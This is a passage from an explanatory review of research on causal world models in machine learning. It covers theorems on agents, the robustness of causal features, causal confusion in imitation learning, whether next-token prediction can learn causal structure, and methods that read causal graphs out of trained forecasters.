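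The premise that decisions don't affect the environment excludes most robotics and game playing. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to hold without this premise, because it mainly simplifies the proofs.

### Agents that pursue goals

A later theorem covers agents whose actions change the environment, but it assumes they perform well across a range of goals rather than a range of interventions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) assumes a fully observable environment with finitely many states. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching a door and then pressing a button, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable.

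The agent's policy then determines the probability p of each transition between states, with an error of at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If p is 0.3 and the agent succeeds half as often as the best possible agent, the maximum error is 0.09 for goals with 101 sub-goals and 0.03 for goals with 1,001. An agent that can pursue very long goals must therefore have learned accurate probabilities, even if it is fairly unreliable.

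The proof relies on either-or goals. Suppose pressing a button sometimes opens a door, and the agent can choose between two goals for the next 100 presses: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. If a capable agent changes its choice when k is near 30, the door's chance of opening on each press is about 0.3.

Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal for all its goals even if its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities. They also tested the extraction method in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's premise, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average. The average error fell with longer goals at about the rate that the theorem gives for the maximum error.

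The "world model" in this theorem contains less information than a full causal model. It predicts the effects of the agent's own actions but generally does not determine the causal direction between two variables at the same moment. An agent could know exactly how its actions affect tomorrow's weather and umbrellas without knowing which causes the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that handling new environments requires strictly more knowledge than handling new goals.

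Two papers from 2026 develop such theorems further. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends the 2025 result to settings with hidden information and randomness. *What Capable Agents Must Know* concerns robust decisions under uncertainty.

### Causal features in 16 datasets

Nastl and Hardt studied a simpler and more common situation, in which someone trains a classifier in one domain and uses it unchanged in another. They sorted the features for each task with the help of published research and advice from a medical practitioner:

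- *Causal* features almost certainly affect the target, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for.
- *Arguably causal* features include all of these, plus features that plausibly affect the target, even if the target may also affect them.
- *Anticausal* features are almost certainly effects of the target.

For diabetes, the causal features include education and past smoking. Diet is only arguably causal, because a diagnosis often leads people to eat differently. High blood pressure is anticausal. The table shows that few features counted as causal in some tasks.

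| Prediction | Domains differ by | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Race | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| High income | US region | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Long stay in intensive care | Type of insurance | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |
| Correct answer by a student | School | 15 | 13 | 9 |

The models that used every feature were also the most accurate in the original domain. On seven of the 16 tasks, models that used only the causal features did little more than predict the more common outcome. This is unsurprising for intensive care, where the five causal features were age, gender, ethnicity, height and weight. So the comparison partly measures how much information each set of features contains.

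But the causal features didn't make the models more stable either. On seven tasks, the models with every feature lost significantly less accuracy in the new domain than those with only causal features. The causal features led to a smaller loss only on hospital mortality, where the model simply predicted the more common outcome. Adding anticausal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain on all five tasks that had such features.

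Nastl and Hardt also tested algorithms that look for causes or invariant features automatically. Invariant risk minimisation and four related methods never beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Causal discovery algorithms usually found no causes, and one listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment.

Nastl and Hardt checked 500 random subsets of features on most tasks, and almost none beat the full set. The exceptions were all in the task about students' answers, where leaving out the skill that a question tests improved accuracy in new schools. The skill clearly affects whether a student answers correctly, so in this case including a *causal* feature reduced accuracy. They report that the mix of skills differs considerably between the training and test schools.

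### Replies and later evidence

Machlanski and colleagues pointed out that many non-causal features were stable, but they also found that some supposedly causal features were not. In the income task, the relation of race and place of birth to income changed considerably between regions. They infer that these features either did not cause income or shared hidden causes with it. *When Shift Happens* (2025) also attributes such shifts to hidden common causes.

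Nastl and Hardt had acknowledged both possibilities, and they offer a third explanation, that causal relations themselves can vary from place to place. Smaller classes, for example, improved teaching results much more in Tennessee than in California. Under any of the three explanations, a researcher who picks out the known causes in a real dataset can't assume that their relation to the target is stable.

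Another reply is that many popular benchmarks don't contain the shifts that would make spurious correlations harmful, as Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* proposes that a benchmark is suitable only if non-causal correlations with the target reverse, or become much weaker, in the new domain. Average scores can also hide failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found coherent subsets of test examples on which spurious correlations did harm, even though results on the whole benchmark suggested otherwise.

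These replies explain the result but don't overturn it, and a study that favoured causal methods reported a similar one. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) trained models on patients aged up to 75 and tested them on older ones. The version that used only causal inputs predicted well, but adding non-causal inputs improved its predictions.

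### Mild and strong shifts

A small example shows when a non-causal feature helps and when it does harm. Suppose we want to predict the severity S of people's hay fever from the amount of pollen X and the number of tissues T they use, all in suitable units:

S := X + N

T := S + M

N and M are independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. The best prediction from pollen alone is X, with an average squared error of 1. The best prediction from both features is (X + T)/2, with an error of 0.5. The table shows what happens to the two predictors, without retraining, if something in a new town raises one variable by k.

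| Change in the new town | Error with pollen only | Error with pollen and tissues |
|---|---|---|
| More pollen | 1 | 0.5 |
| Worse hay fever for the same pollen | 1 + k² | 0.5 + k²/4 |
| More tissues for the same hay fever | 1 | 0.5 + k²/4 |

Tissue use improves the prediction after either of the first two changes, whatever their size. After the second, it also indicates that hay fever has become worse for a reason other than pollen. The causal predictor can do better only after the last change, and only if k is above about 1.4. If people in the new town use slightly more tissues (k = 1), the predictor with both features still has the lower error, at 0.75. If the town hands out free tissues and k is 3, that predictor's error rises to 2.75.

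This fits the simulations by Nastl and Hardt, in which strong shifts favoured causal features only when the shifts affected anticausal features alone. Differences between US regions or types of insurance probably resemble the first two rows of the table, or the last row with a small k.

Unlike either predictor, the agent in Richens and Everitt's theorem has information about what has changed, so it can subtract 3 from the tissue count and bring the error back to 0.5. To make the right correction after *any* change, it needs a model of which variables affect which. The pollen-only predictor doesn't meet the theorem's standard, because its error is at least 0.5 above the best achievable in every row. So the theorem gives no reason to discard non-causal features, since an agent with a causal model can keep using them safely.

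Nastl and Hardt's study therefore doesn't test the theorem. Their models received no description of the shift, and a single fixed rule cannot be close to optimal after every intervention. But the study counts against the common advice to make a predictor more robust by restricting its inputs to causes of the outcome. Nastl and Hardt say they question how realistic the assumptions behind that advice are, not whether the theory is valid. They suggest looking for counterexamples in tasks such as predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals.

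### When acting exposes a wrong causal model

A model can also cause strong shifts itself once it starts to act. In *imitation learning*, a network learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings. De Haan and colleagues showed in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) that the network can treat something that merely accompanies the expert's actions as their cause.

Suppose a driver waits at a red light for 20 seconds while a camera takes ten pictures a second, and the driver sets off in the last one. The rule "if the car is stationary, stay still" is right in 199 of the 200 pictures. In these recordings, the driver's response to the light determined the speed. When a network trained on them drives, its own earlier actions determine the speed, so if it has learned this rule, the car will never move again once it has stopped. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*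 (2026) calls this the inertia problem. It also describes the related copycat problem, in which a network that sees past observations learns to repeat its previous action.

Researchers disagree about why these networks fail. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* mentions earlier work that rejected the causal explanation and blamed *covariate shift* caused by feedback. On that view, the network's small mistakes lead it into situations that are rare in the recordings, where it has had little chance to learn the right action. Both explanations apply to the stationary car, because the network has learned the wrong cause and has seen few examples of a stationary car at a green light.

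More data can help if the recordings contain exceptions to the misleading rule. Every stop at a red light is one, so a network with enough recordings could learn that the driver responds to the light. But sometimes there are no exceptions. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a robot learns to pick up a cup that always stands next to a bowl, and it may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl. More recordings of the same kind would fit that rule equally well. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* describes a case in which a network can reproduce part of its target exactly by copying its input. No amount of data removes this shortcut, because it solves the training task perfectly.

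The problem persists in large models. The same paper reports that general-purpose robot policies can base their actions on the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. The problem also affects networks that learn what people want from comparisons between pairs of behaviours. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes experiments on three robot tasks in which such networks still had the problem even after large numbers of comparisons.

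Most remedies add information that the recordings lack. De Haan and colleagues trained policies for many possible causal graphs, each specifying which inputs the expert responds to, then used targeted interventions to choose among the graphs. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that they demonstrated this in simplified environments with a misleading input added by hand.

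*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting state to find out which inputs to hide from the network, and *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look. A more general remedy, which takes more of the expert's time, is to let the network act and then ask the expert what to do in the situations it reaches. For example, if the car kept waiting at a green light, the expert would tell it to go.

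## Whether learning to predict the next token can produce a causal model

A language model also learns by copying recordings, in this case text that people have already written. During training, it predicts each token from the ones before it and never gets to act and see what happens. Judea Pearl argued in 2018 that no system trained like this could learn to answer questions about interventions. Experiments have since shown that a network can learn to answer them from the right kind of text, but that accurate prediction alone is not enough.

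### Pearl's argument

With one unstated step filled in, the argument in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* runs as follows:

1. Observational data don't determine what an intervention would do.
2. A network trained to predict learns only from data that it receives passively.
3. Data that a network receives passively are observational.
4. Therefore such a network can't get beyond questions of association.

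Pearl adds that a better training objective would not help, because the problem is in the data. In one of his examples, a shop wants to know what will happen if it doubles a price. Its sales records show what customers did when the price was high in the past, but the price may have been high because of something, such as a shortage, that also changed how much people wanted to buy.

The weak part of the argument is its unstated step. The premise about observational data is sound and is supported by the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, although further assumptions sometimes make it possible to draw causal conclusions from such data. The premise about passive learning is true of the main phase of a language model's training, though companies usually follow this with feedback on the model's own outputs.

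### Experiments described in text

Suppose the training text includes a diary of the street with the umbrellas. Most entries record whether the umbrellas were open and whether it rained. A few say that a film crew opened all the umbrellas, and then record the weather. To predict the weather well, a network must give rain a probability of 0.79 when an ordinary entry says the umbrellas were open, but 0.3 when the entry says the film crew opened them. The second probability is the chance of rain under an intervention, yet the network can learn it by counting words, because the diary mentions the film crew and the network can condition on that as it would on any other text.

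In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) object to Pearl by pointing out that the data in a scientific paper don't become observational because someone reads the paper instead of writing it. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) make the same point in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, using *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Before eating a cake, Alice works out that she will get into the garden whether it makes her larger or smaller, and the story then describes what the cake does.

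The objection is consistent with Pearl's hierarchy. Pearl's rule is that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one, and a report of an experiment is information about an intervention. According to Butkus (2025), Pearl acknowledged in a 2023 interview that text contains causal information, but held that language models memorise and recite it without having a causal model.

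Rich observations alone don't guarantee that a network will learn a causal model. A film of a street would show rain starting before umbrellas open, but order in time doesn't establish causation, since a barometer falls before a storm without causing it. The shortest description of a large amount of such film might well be a description of physics, but preferring short descriptions is an assumption that goes beyond the data, and nothing guarantees that training will make a network prefer the right description.

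If the text does report interventions, a network might still only repeat those reports. It could learn from the diary how likely rain is after a film crew visits. With a causal model, it could also answer questions that no diary entry answers.

### 59,049 small causal models

Butkus and Kriegeskorte built a test of this kind using an artificial language, so that they knew exactly what the text contained. It describes causal models with four variables, in which each variable depends on the earlier ones. The equation for the third, for example, is

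V₃ := w₃₃ + w₁₃V₁ + w₂₃V₂ + U₃

where w₃₃ is a constant, w₁₃ and w₂₃ are the weights of the arrows from V₁ and V₂, and U₃ is Gaussian noise with variance 0.1. A whole model has six arrow weights and four constants. Each of these ten numbers is −1, 0 or 1, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible models. Each model has an arbitrary four-letter code as its name.

The training text consists of two types of string:

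- A *data string* names a model, sets up to two variables to chosen values, and lists one random sample of the results.
- An *inference string* names a model, gives one or two observed values and up to two interventions, and states the correct counterfactual mean and standard deviation of each variable.

Suppose a model has V₁ := U₁ and V₂ := V₁ + U₂, and V₂ was 3. An inference string could require a network to work out what V₂ would have been if someone had set V₁ to −2. The two noise terms have the same variance, so the best guess is that each contributed 1.5. Keeping U₂ at 1.5 and setting V₁ to −2 gives V₂ = −2 + 1.5 = −0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. A network that ignored the observation that V₂ was 3 would answer −2.

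Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained a 12-layer transformer to predict the next token of such strings, in 300 rounds of about 1.2 million strings each. They chose 1,000 causal models at random and left all their inference strings out of training. The training data still included about 3,000 data strings for each of these models, but no counterfactual answers. The table gives the transformer's average error on counterfactual means.

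| | Network | Always giving the average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Models with both types of string | 0.017 | 2.340 |
| Models with data strings only | 0.016 | 2.237 |

The numbers in the text have one decimal place, so these errors are much smaller than 0.1, the smallest difference the network could express. Its standard deviations were also almost perfect.

The network cannot have memorised the answers for the 1,000 models, because the text did not contain them. It must have inferred from noisy samples how each model behaves, then applied a calculation it had learned from the other 58,049. In the NeurIPS version of the paper, Butkus and Kriegeskorte describe this as combining discovered causal structures with a learned inference algorithm.

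### Reading the weights and changing one

Butkus and Kriegeskorte then looked for the causal model inside the network. They recorded the network's activations just after it read a model's four-letter code, and trained linear probes to predict each of the ten numbers. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. The table shows each probe's accuracy on another 1,000 models, using the layer where that probe was most accurate.

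| Equation for | Constant | Weight on V₁ | Weight on V₂ | Weight on V₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V₁ | 100% | | | |
| V₂ | 70% | 76% | | |
| V₃ | 56% | 67% | 77% | |
| V₄ | 50% | 65% | 66% | 69% |

These results show that the activations contain information about the causal model, but the probes recover only part of it. If the probes' errors were independent, they would get all ten numbers right for only about 2% of models. The network answers almost every question correctly, so it must have information that the linear probes miss. The network may store some of this information in a non-linear form. Butkus mentions that the researchers also used non-linear probes. The network may also compute some of the numbers only after processing the question. The probes score perfectly only on the constant of V₁, which is also the average of V₁ when nobody intervenes. Perhaps the network represents averages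 rather than constants.

To test whether the network uses this information, Butkus and Kriegeskorte asked it about a model with no arrow from V₁ to V₂. Given that V₁ had been −0.8 and V₄ had been −0.3, the network had to predict what each variable would have been if V₃ had been set to 0.9. They then adjusted the network's activations by gradient descent until the probe's output indicated an arrow from V₁ to V₂ with weight 1. Adding this arrow can change the correct answers for V₂ and V₄, but not for V₁ and V₃, whose values the question fixes. After the edit, the network's predictions matched the correct answers for the altered model.

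This is better evidence than the probes alone, but it is unclear why following the probe worked so well. The edit was to layer 3, where the probe for that weight was right only 40% of the time. The NeurIPS version also reports predictable effects from such edits.

### What the training text supplied

In every one of the 59,049 models, the arrows run from lower-numbered variables to higher-numbered ones, so the network had to learn which arrows exist and how strong they are, but not which way they point. This makes the problem much easier, because when the order is known and the noise terms are independent, observational data alone are enough to determine every weight, by regressing each variable on the ones before it. Shuffling the labels, so that V₄ caused V₁ in some models and V₁ caused V₄ in others, would test whether the network can discover causal direction.

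A special token also marks every intervention in the text. Ordinary writing has no such token, so a reader often can't tell from a sentence about open umbrellas whether people opened them because of the rain or for some other reason.

The training data also included exact counterfactual answers for 58,049 models. These matter because experiments alone don't settle counterfactuals, as the two rules for opening umbrellas showed. Here the inference strings remove that ambiguity by showing that noise is added, and the 1,000 withheld models follow the same rule. People write about what might have happened, but they seldom give exact answers like these.

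The experiment therefore resembles CSIvA and AVICI, which learned their assumptions from a simulator and applied them to new datasets from the same family, but its transformer had no special architecture or objective for causal discovery. Butkus and Kriegeskorte call their setting a toy one and claim only to challenge the view that causal reasoning *cannot* emerge from training on prediction. Their results justify that claim, but they don't show whether ordinary text contains enough information for the same thing to happen.

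### Learning how to experiment

A network that doesn't know how a system works might still know how to find out. Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a long series of short games, each with a different causal system of five variables, one of them hidden. In the version with interventions, a game went as follows:

1. For four steps, the agent sets one visible variable at a time to 5 and sees the values of the others.
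2. The game sets a random visible variable to −5 and tells the agent which one.
3. The agent picks a variable and receives its value as a reward.

Picking a variable at random earns −1.25 on average, and only avoiding the disturbed variable earns 0. To do better, the agent has to know which variables the disturbance will raise or lower. After training, the researchers froze the network's weights, so it could keep what it learned about a new system only in its activations. They tested it on 408 systems it had never seen and found that agents could choose informative interventions and use the results.

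In another version, agents received only observations before the final step, but they could still draw some causal conclusions. If the game sets a variable to −5, someone who reasons by association would expect its causes to be low too, because they usually are when the variable is low. This is a mistake, since setting a variable doesn't change its causes. In one example from Dasgupta and colleagues, a trained agent avoids this mistake, while the best purely associative strategy makes it.

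This is consistent with the rule that observations don't determine the effects of interventions. Arrows ran only from earlier variables to later ones, as in the experiment by Butkus and Kriegeskorte. The rewards during training also came from systems in which the game had just intervened, so the agents learned from them what interventions do.

These agents learned by trial and error, but Lampinen and colleagues asked whether an agent could learn to experiment just by copying an expert. They recorded the expert as it set each of five variables (A to E) in turn, observed the results, and then chose the best intervention for raising a particular variable. A transformer learned to predict the expert's actions.

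In the recordings, D never affected E, even indirectly, although common causes could make the two correlate. In the test, D was the strongest influence on E. The agent had to discover this through its own experiments and then use D to raise E. It earned close to the maximum reward, and its choices matched the best ones more often than four simpler rules did. Two rules relied on correlations, one repeated whichever action had produced the highest value, and one repeated the action that had changed the target most, reversing its sign if necessary. With ten variables and a cue showing which five mattered, the agent also experimented correctly on combinations that were not in the recordings.

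So the agent had learned a procedure that worked on causal relations absent from its training data. But it had seen many examples of good experiments, and the expert relied only on results the agent could also see. Lampinen and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Ortega and colleagues that demonstrations alone are generally not enough to train an agent to imitate an expert that has information the agent lacks.

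Explanations can supply information that the recordings lack. In another task by Lampinen and colleagues, the rewarded object differed from the others in colour, shape and texture all at once, so agents could not tell from the rewards which property mattered. The researchers also trained some agents to predict explanations that mentioned only shape. When a later test separated the three properties, those agents chose by shape. Pearl had said that a learner needs some reference to the world outside the data, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that explanations could provide it.

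Finally, they tried a similar task on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. The model had to experiment on objects described in text to find out which property earned a reward. Its prompt contained four worked examples in which the answer was always one of two properties, and the answer in the test was the third. Chinchilla succeeded, but only when the examples included explanations or reasoning. The researchers had selected the examples that worked best for the two familiar properties, so this result shows what the model could do with a very good prompt.

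### Counterfactuals within a prompt

Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained their network on thousands of samples from each model. It is harder to answer a counterfactual question about a system that first appears in the network's prompt. Dasgupta and colleagues tested a version of this task and report that agents could predict what would have happened on the previous step under a different intervention.

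A language model's prompt might list the hours of rain and the number of umbrellas a shop sold on each of many days. Suppose sales are twice the hours of rain plus noise. On the last day it rained for 3 hours and the shop sold 7 umbrellas. How many would it have sold if it had rained for 5 hours? The noise that day was 7 − 2 × 3 = 1, so the answer is 2 × 5 + 1 = 11. An ordinary forecast for a *new* day with 5 hours of rain would be 10.

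Training on prediction can teach a network to find the factor of two. If the order of the days carries no information, Bruno de Finetti's theorem implies that a long series of days behaves like independent draws from one distribution with unknown parameters. A good predictor therefore has to infer those parameters from the days already listed.

However, the parameters describe only how rain and sales vary together. As with the umbrella rules, different assumptions about the noise can fit the same records but give different answers to counterfactual questions. To answer these questions correctly, the network therefore needs either an assumption that the noise is additive or training text in which people have answered such questions correctly.

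### Predicting orbits without finding the force

The orbit experiments in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) are the main evidence on the other side. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which predicted their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. Newton's law also applies to problems that Kepler's geometry doesn't cover. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

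Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further on small sets of examples from new tasks to see how it would generalise. If it had learned to represent a solar system by its masses, positions and velocities, it should have given similar answers for systems where those quantities were similar. Instead, it often gave similar answers for very different systems and different answers for similar ones.

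In a more concrete test, the new task was to predict the force on each planet in our solar system after training on 1% of the points along the orbits. The predictions were poor. A very simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities did well by averaging the forces at the two most similar labelled points, so the examples contained enough information for the task.

Vafa and colleagues also trained the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of systems, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. They did this for five samples of systems and got five different formulas, none of which resembled Newton's law. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The same search found Newton's law every time when applied to predictions based on the true quantities. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it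 used a different law for each sample. The formulas may not support that conclusion, since such a search returns some formula for any set of predictions. It is safer to conclude that the network's predictions followed no simple law.

The force on a planet depends on its mass, but the network can't work out that mass from the orbit because, in the simulation, it doesn't affect the planet's path. Vafa and colleagues addressed this objection to the test. For our solar system, they rescaled the forces along each orbit so that the mass cancelled out. In the larger test, they included two labelled forces from every test system, which is enough to determine the unknown constant. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with more comparable masses, both of which move. That network did no better, and the best formula for its predictions was m₁/eʳ.

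A second experiment, on the board game Othello, suggests how a network can predict orbits so well without finding the force. Networks trained on lists of moves learned to predict mostly legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained these networks further to reconstruct the board, the networks often got some squares wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The networks had recovered enough of the board to predict the next move. Training on prediction does not require a network to distinguish two boards that allow the same continuations.

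Something similar probably happened with the orbits. Vafa and colleagues generated them by solving Kepler's equation, so a network could predict every position from the geometry of ellipses without representing a force. In the training data, nobody pushes a planet or doubles the sun's mass. Kepler's geometry and Newton's law therefore fit the data equally well and differ only in their predictions of what would happen after such a change, like the two theories of rain and umbrellas.

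The training text in Butkus and Kriegeskorte's experiment contained both interventions and counterfactual answers, which may explain why their network succeeded where the orbit network failed. But their network was also tested on a type of question it had been trained to answer about other causal models, while predicting forces was a new task for the orbit network. A fairer comparison would train their network further on a task absent from its text, such as counting the causes of a variable, and measure how many examples it needed.

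The orbit experiments also don't show what information the network contains, because it might represent a planet's velocity and still fail to use it when learning a new task from a few examples. Vafa and colleagues tested adaptation because people mostly use large pretrained networks for new tasks. In Othello, the networks that scored better on their measure also did better on new tasks about the board, such as predicting which player had more pieces.

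### Building in the laws of motion

A network can recover the law of gravity if its designers supply some of the physics. Lemos and colleagues showed this in 2023, in work cited by Vafa and colleagues. They built Newton's laws of motion into a graph neural network, a type that represents objects and the relations between them, and trained it on orbital data.

The laws of motion relate force to acceleration, which we can calculate from a series of closely spaced positions. They also require two bodies to exert equal and opposite forces on each other. Given these laws, the network only has to learn how the force depends on mass and distance. The designers supplied the idea that a force acts between each pair of bodies, which the transformer didn't find for itself.

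A weaker assumption might also help: giving the network only the last three positions, a short time apart. It would then have to rely on something closer to velocity and acceleration, whereas the transformer could use a long history of positions, which is convenient for fitting an ellipse. Half of the transformer's training sequences recorded positions six months apart, enough time for the Earth to reach the other side of the sun. But the spacing can't be the whole explanation, because Vafa and colleagues found similar results when they used the same interval for every sequence.

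## Reading a causal graph out of a trained forecaster

The orbit network predicted orbits almost perfectly without finding the law behind them. A causal graph contains less information than a law. Several researchers argue that any good forecaster of a sequence must contain at least the graph, and that they can extract it without further training.

### Granger causality

The argument builds on a definition that the economist Clive Granger proposed in 1969. X *Granger-causes* Y if the past of X improves forecasts of Y that already use the past of Y and of every other relevant variable. In *Causal Local States*, Braun, Fischbach and colleagues (2026) turn this definition into a procedure. For each variable, they train forecasters on different sets of inputs and keep the smallest set that forecasts the variable nearly as well as possible. On simulated systems of up to 90 variables, made up of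 separate groups of three, the procedure found at least 80% of the links within groups and almost none between them.

Time order determines the direction of each arrow, since a cause can't come after its effect. The table of rain and umbrellas didn't show the direction because it recorded both only once a day. In a minute-by-minute record, past rain would improve a forecast of umbrellas, but past umbrellas would add little to a forecast of rain already based on past rain.

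Time order doesn't help with hidden common causes. Suppose air pressure P moves a barometer B after one hour and brings storms S after two:

B(t) := P(t − 1) + M

S(t) := P(t − 2) + N

For simplicity, let P be a fresh random draw every hour, and let P, M and N all have variance 1. If the record includes the pressure, the best forecast of S(t) is P(t − 2), with an error of 1, and the barometer adds nothing. If the record omits the pressure, the best forecast is half the last barometer reading, which lowers the error from 2 to 1.5. The barometer then Granger-causes storms, although holding its needle still would not prevent them. More data would not change this result, because the forecast is correct. A noisy pressure sensor would cause a milder form of this problem, since the barometer would still add some information.

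### Slopes of a forecast

Braun and colleagues train many forecasters to find each variable's inputs. Getting the graph from a single trained forecaster requires a *readout*, a rule that turns some property of the network into arrows. In *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) train a transformer to forecast several time series and use its slopes, which measure how much each forecast changes when one past input changes slightly. In the storm example, the slope for the barometer is 0 if the record includes the pressure and 0.5 if it doesn't.

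They prove that an input is a direct cause exactly when the log-probability of the outcome has a non-zero average squared slope with respect to that input. This also catches inputs that change only the spread of the outcome. The theorem has four main conditions:

- Hidden variables don't create a dependence between a variable and something that doesn't cause it.
- No effect happens within a single time step.
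- The forecaster's input goes back far enough to include every direct cause.
- The data satisfy faithfulness.

The condition on hidden variables rules out the barometer problem by assumption. Despite the paper's title, the theorem has little to do with transformers, and Wang and colleagues note that it applies to any model that fits the conditional distribution. The theorem also assumes a perfect fit. A nearly perfect forecaster can still have quite wrong slopes, just as a fine ripple barely changes a curve's height but makes it steep in places.

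The readout therefore has to be tested in experiments. Wang and colleagues approximated the slopes with *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which traces a forecast back through the network to its inputs. They then kept the k highest-scoring inputs for each variable, where the user chooses k. In simulations, this method matched or beat established methods overall. Some older methods needed less data when the relations were linear, but the transformer did better on non-linear relations and long delays once it had enough data.

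Accuracy fell as more variables were hidden, because the transformer learned false links. Passing its graph to an older algorithm designed for hidden causes improved the result substantially.

### Event logs

Math and Lienhart (2026), in *TRACE*, work with sequences of discrete events, such as the fault codes that a car records. Their readout uses the forecaster's probabilities. Suppose a model gives a radar fault a probability of 0.10 at the next step, but 0.40 once it knows that the battery is low. The information gained, in units called nats, is

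0.4 log(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 log(0.6/0.9) = 0.31

TRACE averages such gains over many possible histories and draws an arrow between two events if the average exceeds a threshold. When other events lie between the two, it replaces them with random events so that no indirect influence can pass through them. This is a sensible way to isolate direct effects, but it requires the forecaster to make predictions on sequences unlike any in its training data.

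The method assumes that the log records every common cause, that the forecaster is close to perfect, and that every true link is strong enough to stand out from the forecaster's errors. Math and Lienhart prove an upper limit on the error in the information measure, and this limit shrinks as the forecaster's loss approaches the minimum possible. They conclude that training a better forecaster also improves causal discovery.

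However, the limit is too loose to explain Math and Lienhart's results. The guarantee covers only links that carry more than twice the limit, and a yes-or-no event can't carry more than 0.69 nats. By their formula, an excess loss of 0.05 nats per step gives a limit of 1.14 nats, which rules out every link. For any link to qualify, the excess loss would have to be below about 0.002 nats, and the forecasters in their experiments were much less accurate than that. They acknowledge that the threshold that worked best, about 0.00001, was orders of magnitude below the theoretical limit.

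TRACE did better in experiments than the theory would suggest. On simulated sequences with 1,000 event types, it had an F1 score of 0.91. (F1 combines the share of reported arrows that are real with the share of real arrows that the method reports, and 1 is perfect.) A Granger-style readout of the same forecaster scored 0.69, and attention weights from a separate transformer scored 0.50. The comparison may have favoured TRACE, because Math and Lienhart used the same measure of difference as TRACE to decide which arrows were real. They randomised an event in the simulator and checked whether the distribution of a later event shifted by more than a set amount on that measure.

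They also tested TRACE on incomplete records, replacing events with noise or deleting steps at random. With 40% of the history corrupted, more than 80% of the reported arrows were still correct. But neither test included a common cause that was missing from every sequence. If cold weather triggers two car faults an hour apart and the log doesn't record the temperature, TRACE would draw an arrow between them. When they applied TRACE to real car logs with about 29,100 event types, it produced a detailed graph of how faults spread, but there was no known graph to compare it with.

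In *Your Autoregressive Model Already Knows the Causal Graph* (2026), the same researchers extended the tests to non-linear simulations. *SEQ2CAUSE* (Math, 2026) uses one forecaster to find the causes of both events and final outcomes, in single sequences and in whole datasets. Math concludes that every large next-token model is "for free, a causal discovery engine". That is too strong, because the method still assumes that there are no hidden common causes, and most of what causes the words in a text lies outside the text.

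### Attention and tokens

Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, extract a causal graph from the attention weights in a transformer's last attention layer. They treat these weights as a table of each token's total influence on each other token. For example, in a linear causal model with arrows A → B → C, each of weight 0.5, the total influence of A on C is 0.25. From the table they calculate how the tokens should correlate, then run independence tests. In this example, the tests would show that A and C are independent given B, so there is no direct arrow between them.

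The readout assumes linear relations and independent Gaussian noise, and it gives each sequence its own graph. Unlike TRACE, it allows for hidden common causes and can leave the direction of an arrow undecided. The noise assumption is doubtful because Rohekar and colleagues treat the inputs to the last attention layer as the independent noise terms, but earlier layers have already mixed information between tokens.

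They tested the method on transformers that had learned to predict human players' moves in Othello and chess. In one Othello opening, the graph showed the third move as an effect of the first move alone, and the third move was indeed legal only because the first had flipped a disc. On sequences of random legal moves, the transformers were more likely to continue with a legal move when the results of the independence tests were clear-cut. Switching off the parts of the attention layer with the clearest graphs did more harm than switching off those with the least clear graphs.

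These results show that the attention patterns matter for playing legally. They are weak evidence that the graphs are correct, since Rohekar and colleagues checked whether moves were legal rather than whether the graphs' arrows were right. A transformer may just have sharper attention patterns in positions it handles well. Wang and colleagues found that attention weights revealed little about the true graph in deep transformers but much more in one-layer transformers.

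In *Models with a Cause*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2026) asked whether language models learn the statistical properties that such methods need. They proved that existing algorithms can recover a unique causal model from token sequences, given the time order and standard causal assumptions. They then trained transformers on synthetic sequences from mixtures of Markov chains, in which each token depends only on the one before it. The transformers learned the right conditional independences, and also learned that two sequences with the same first token and the same transitions are equally likely, whatever order the transitions come in.

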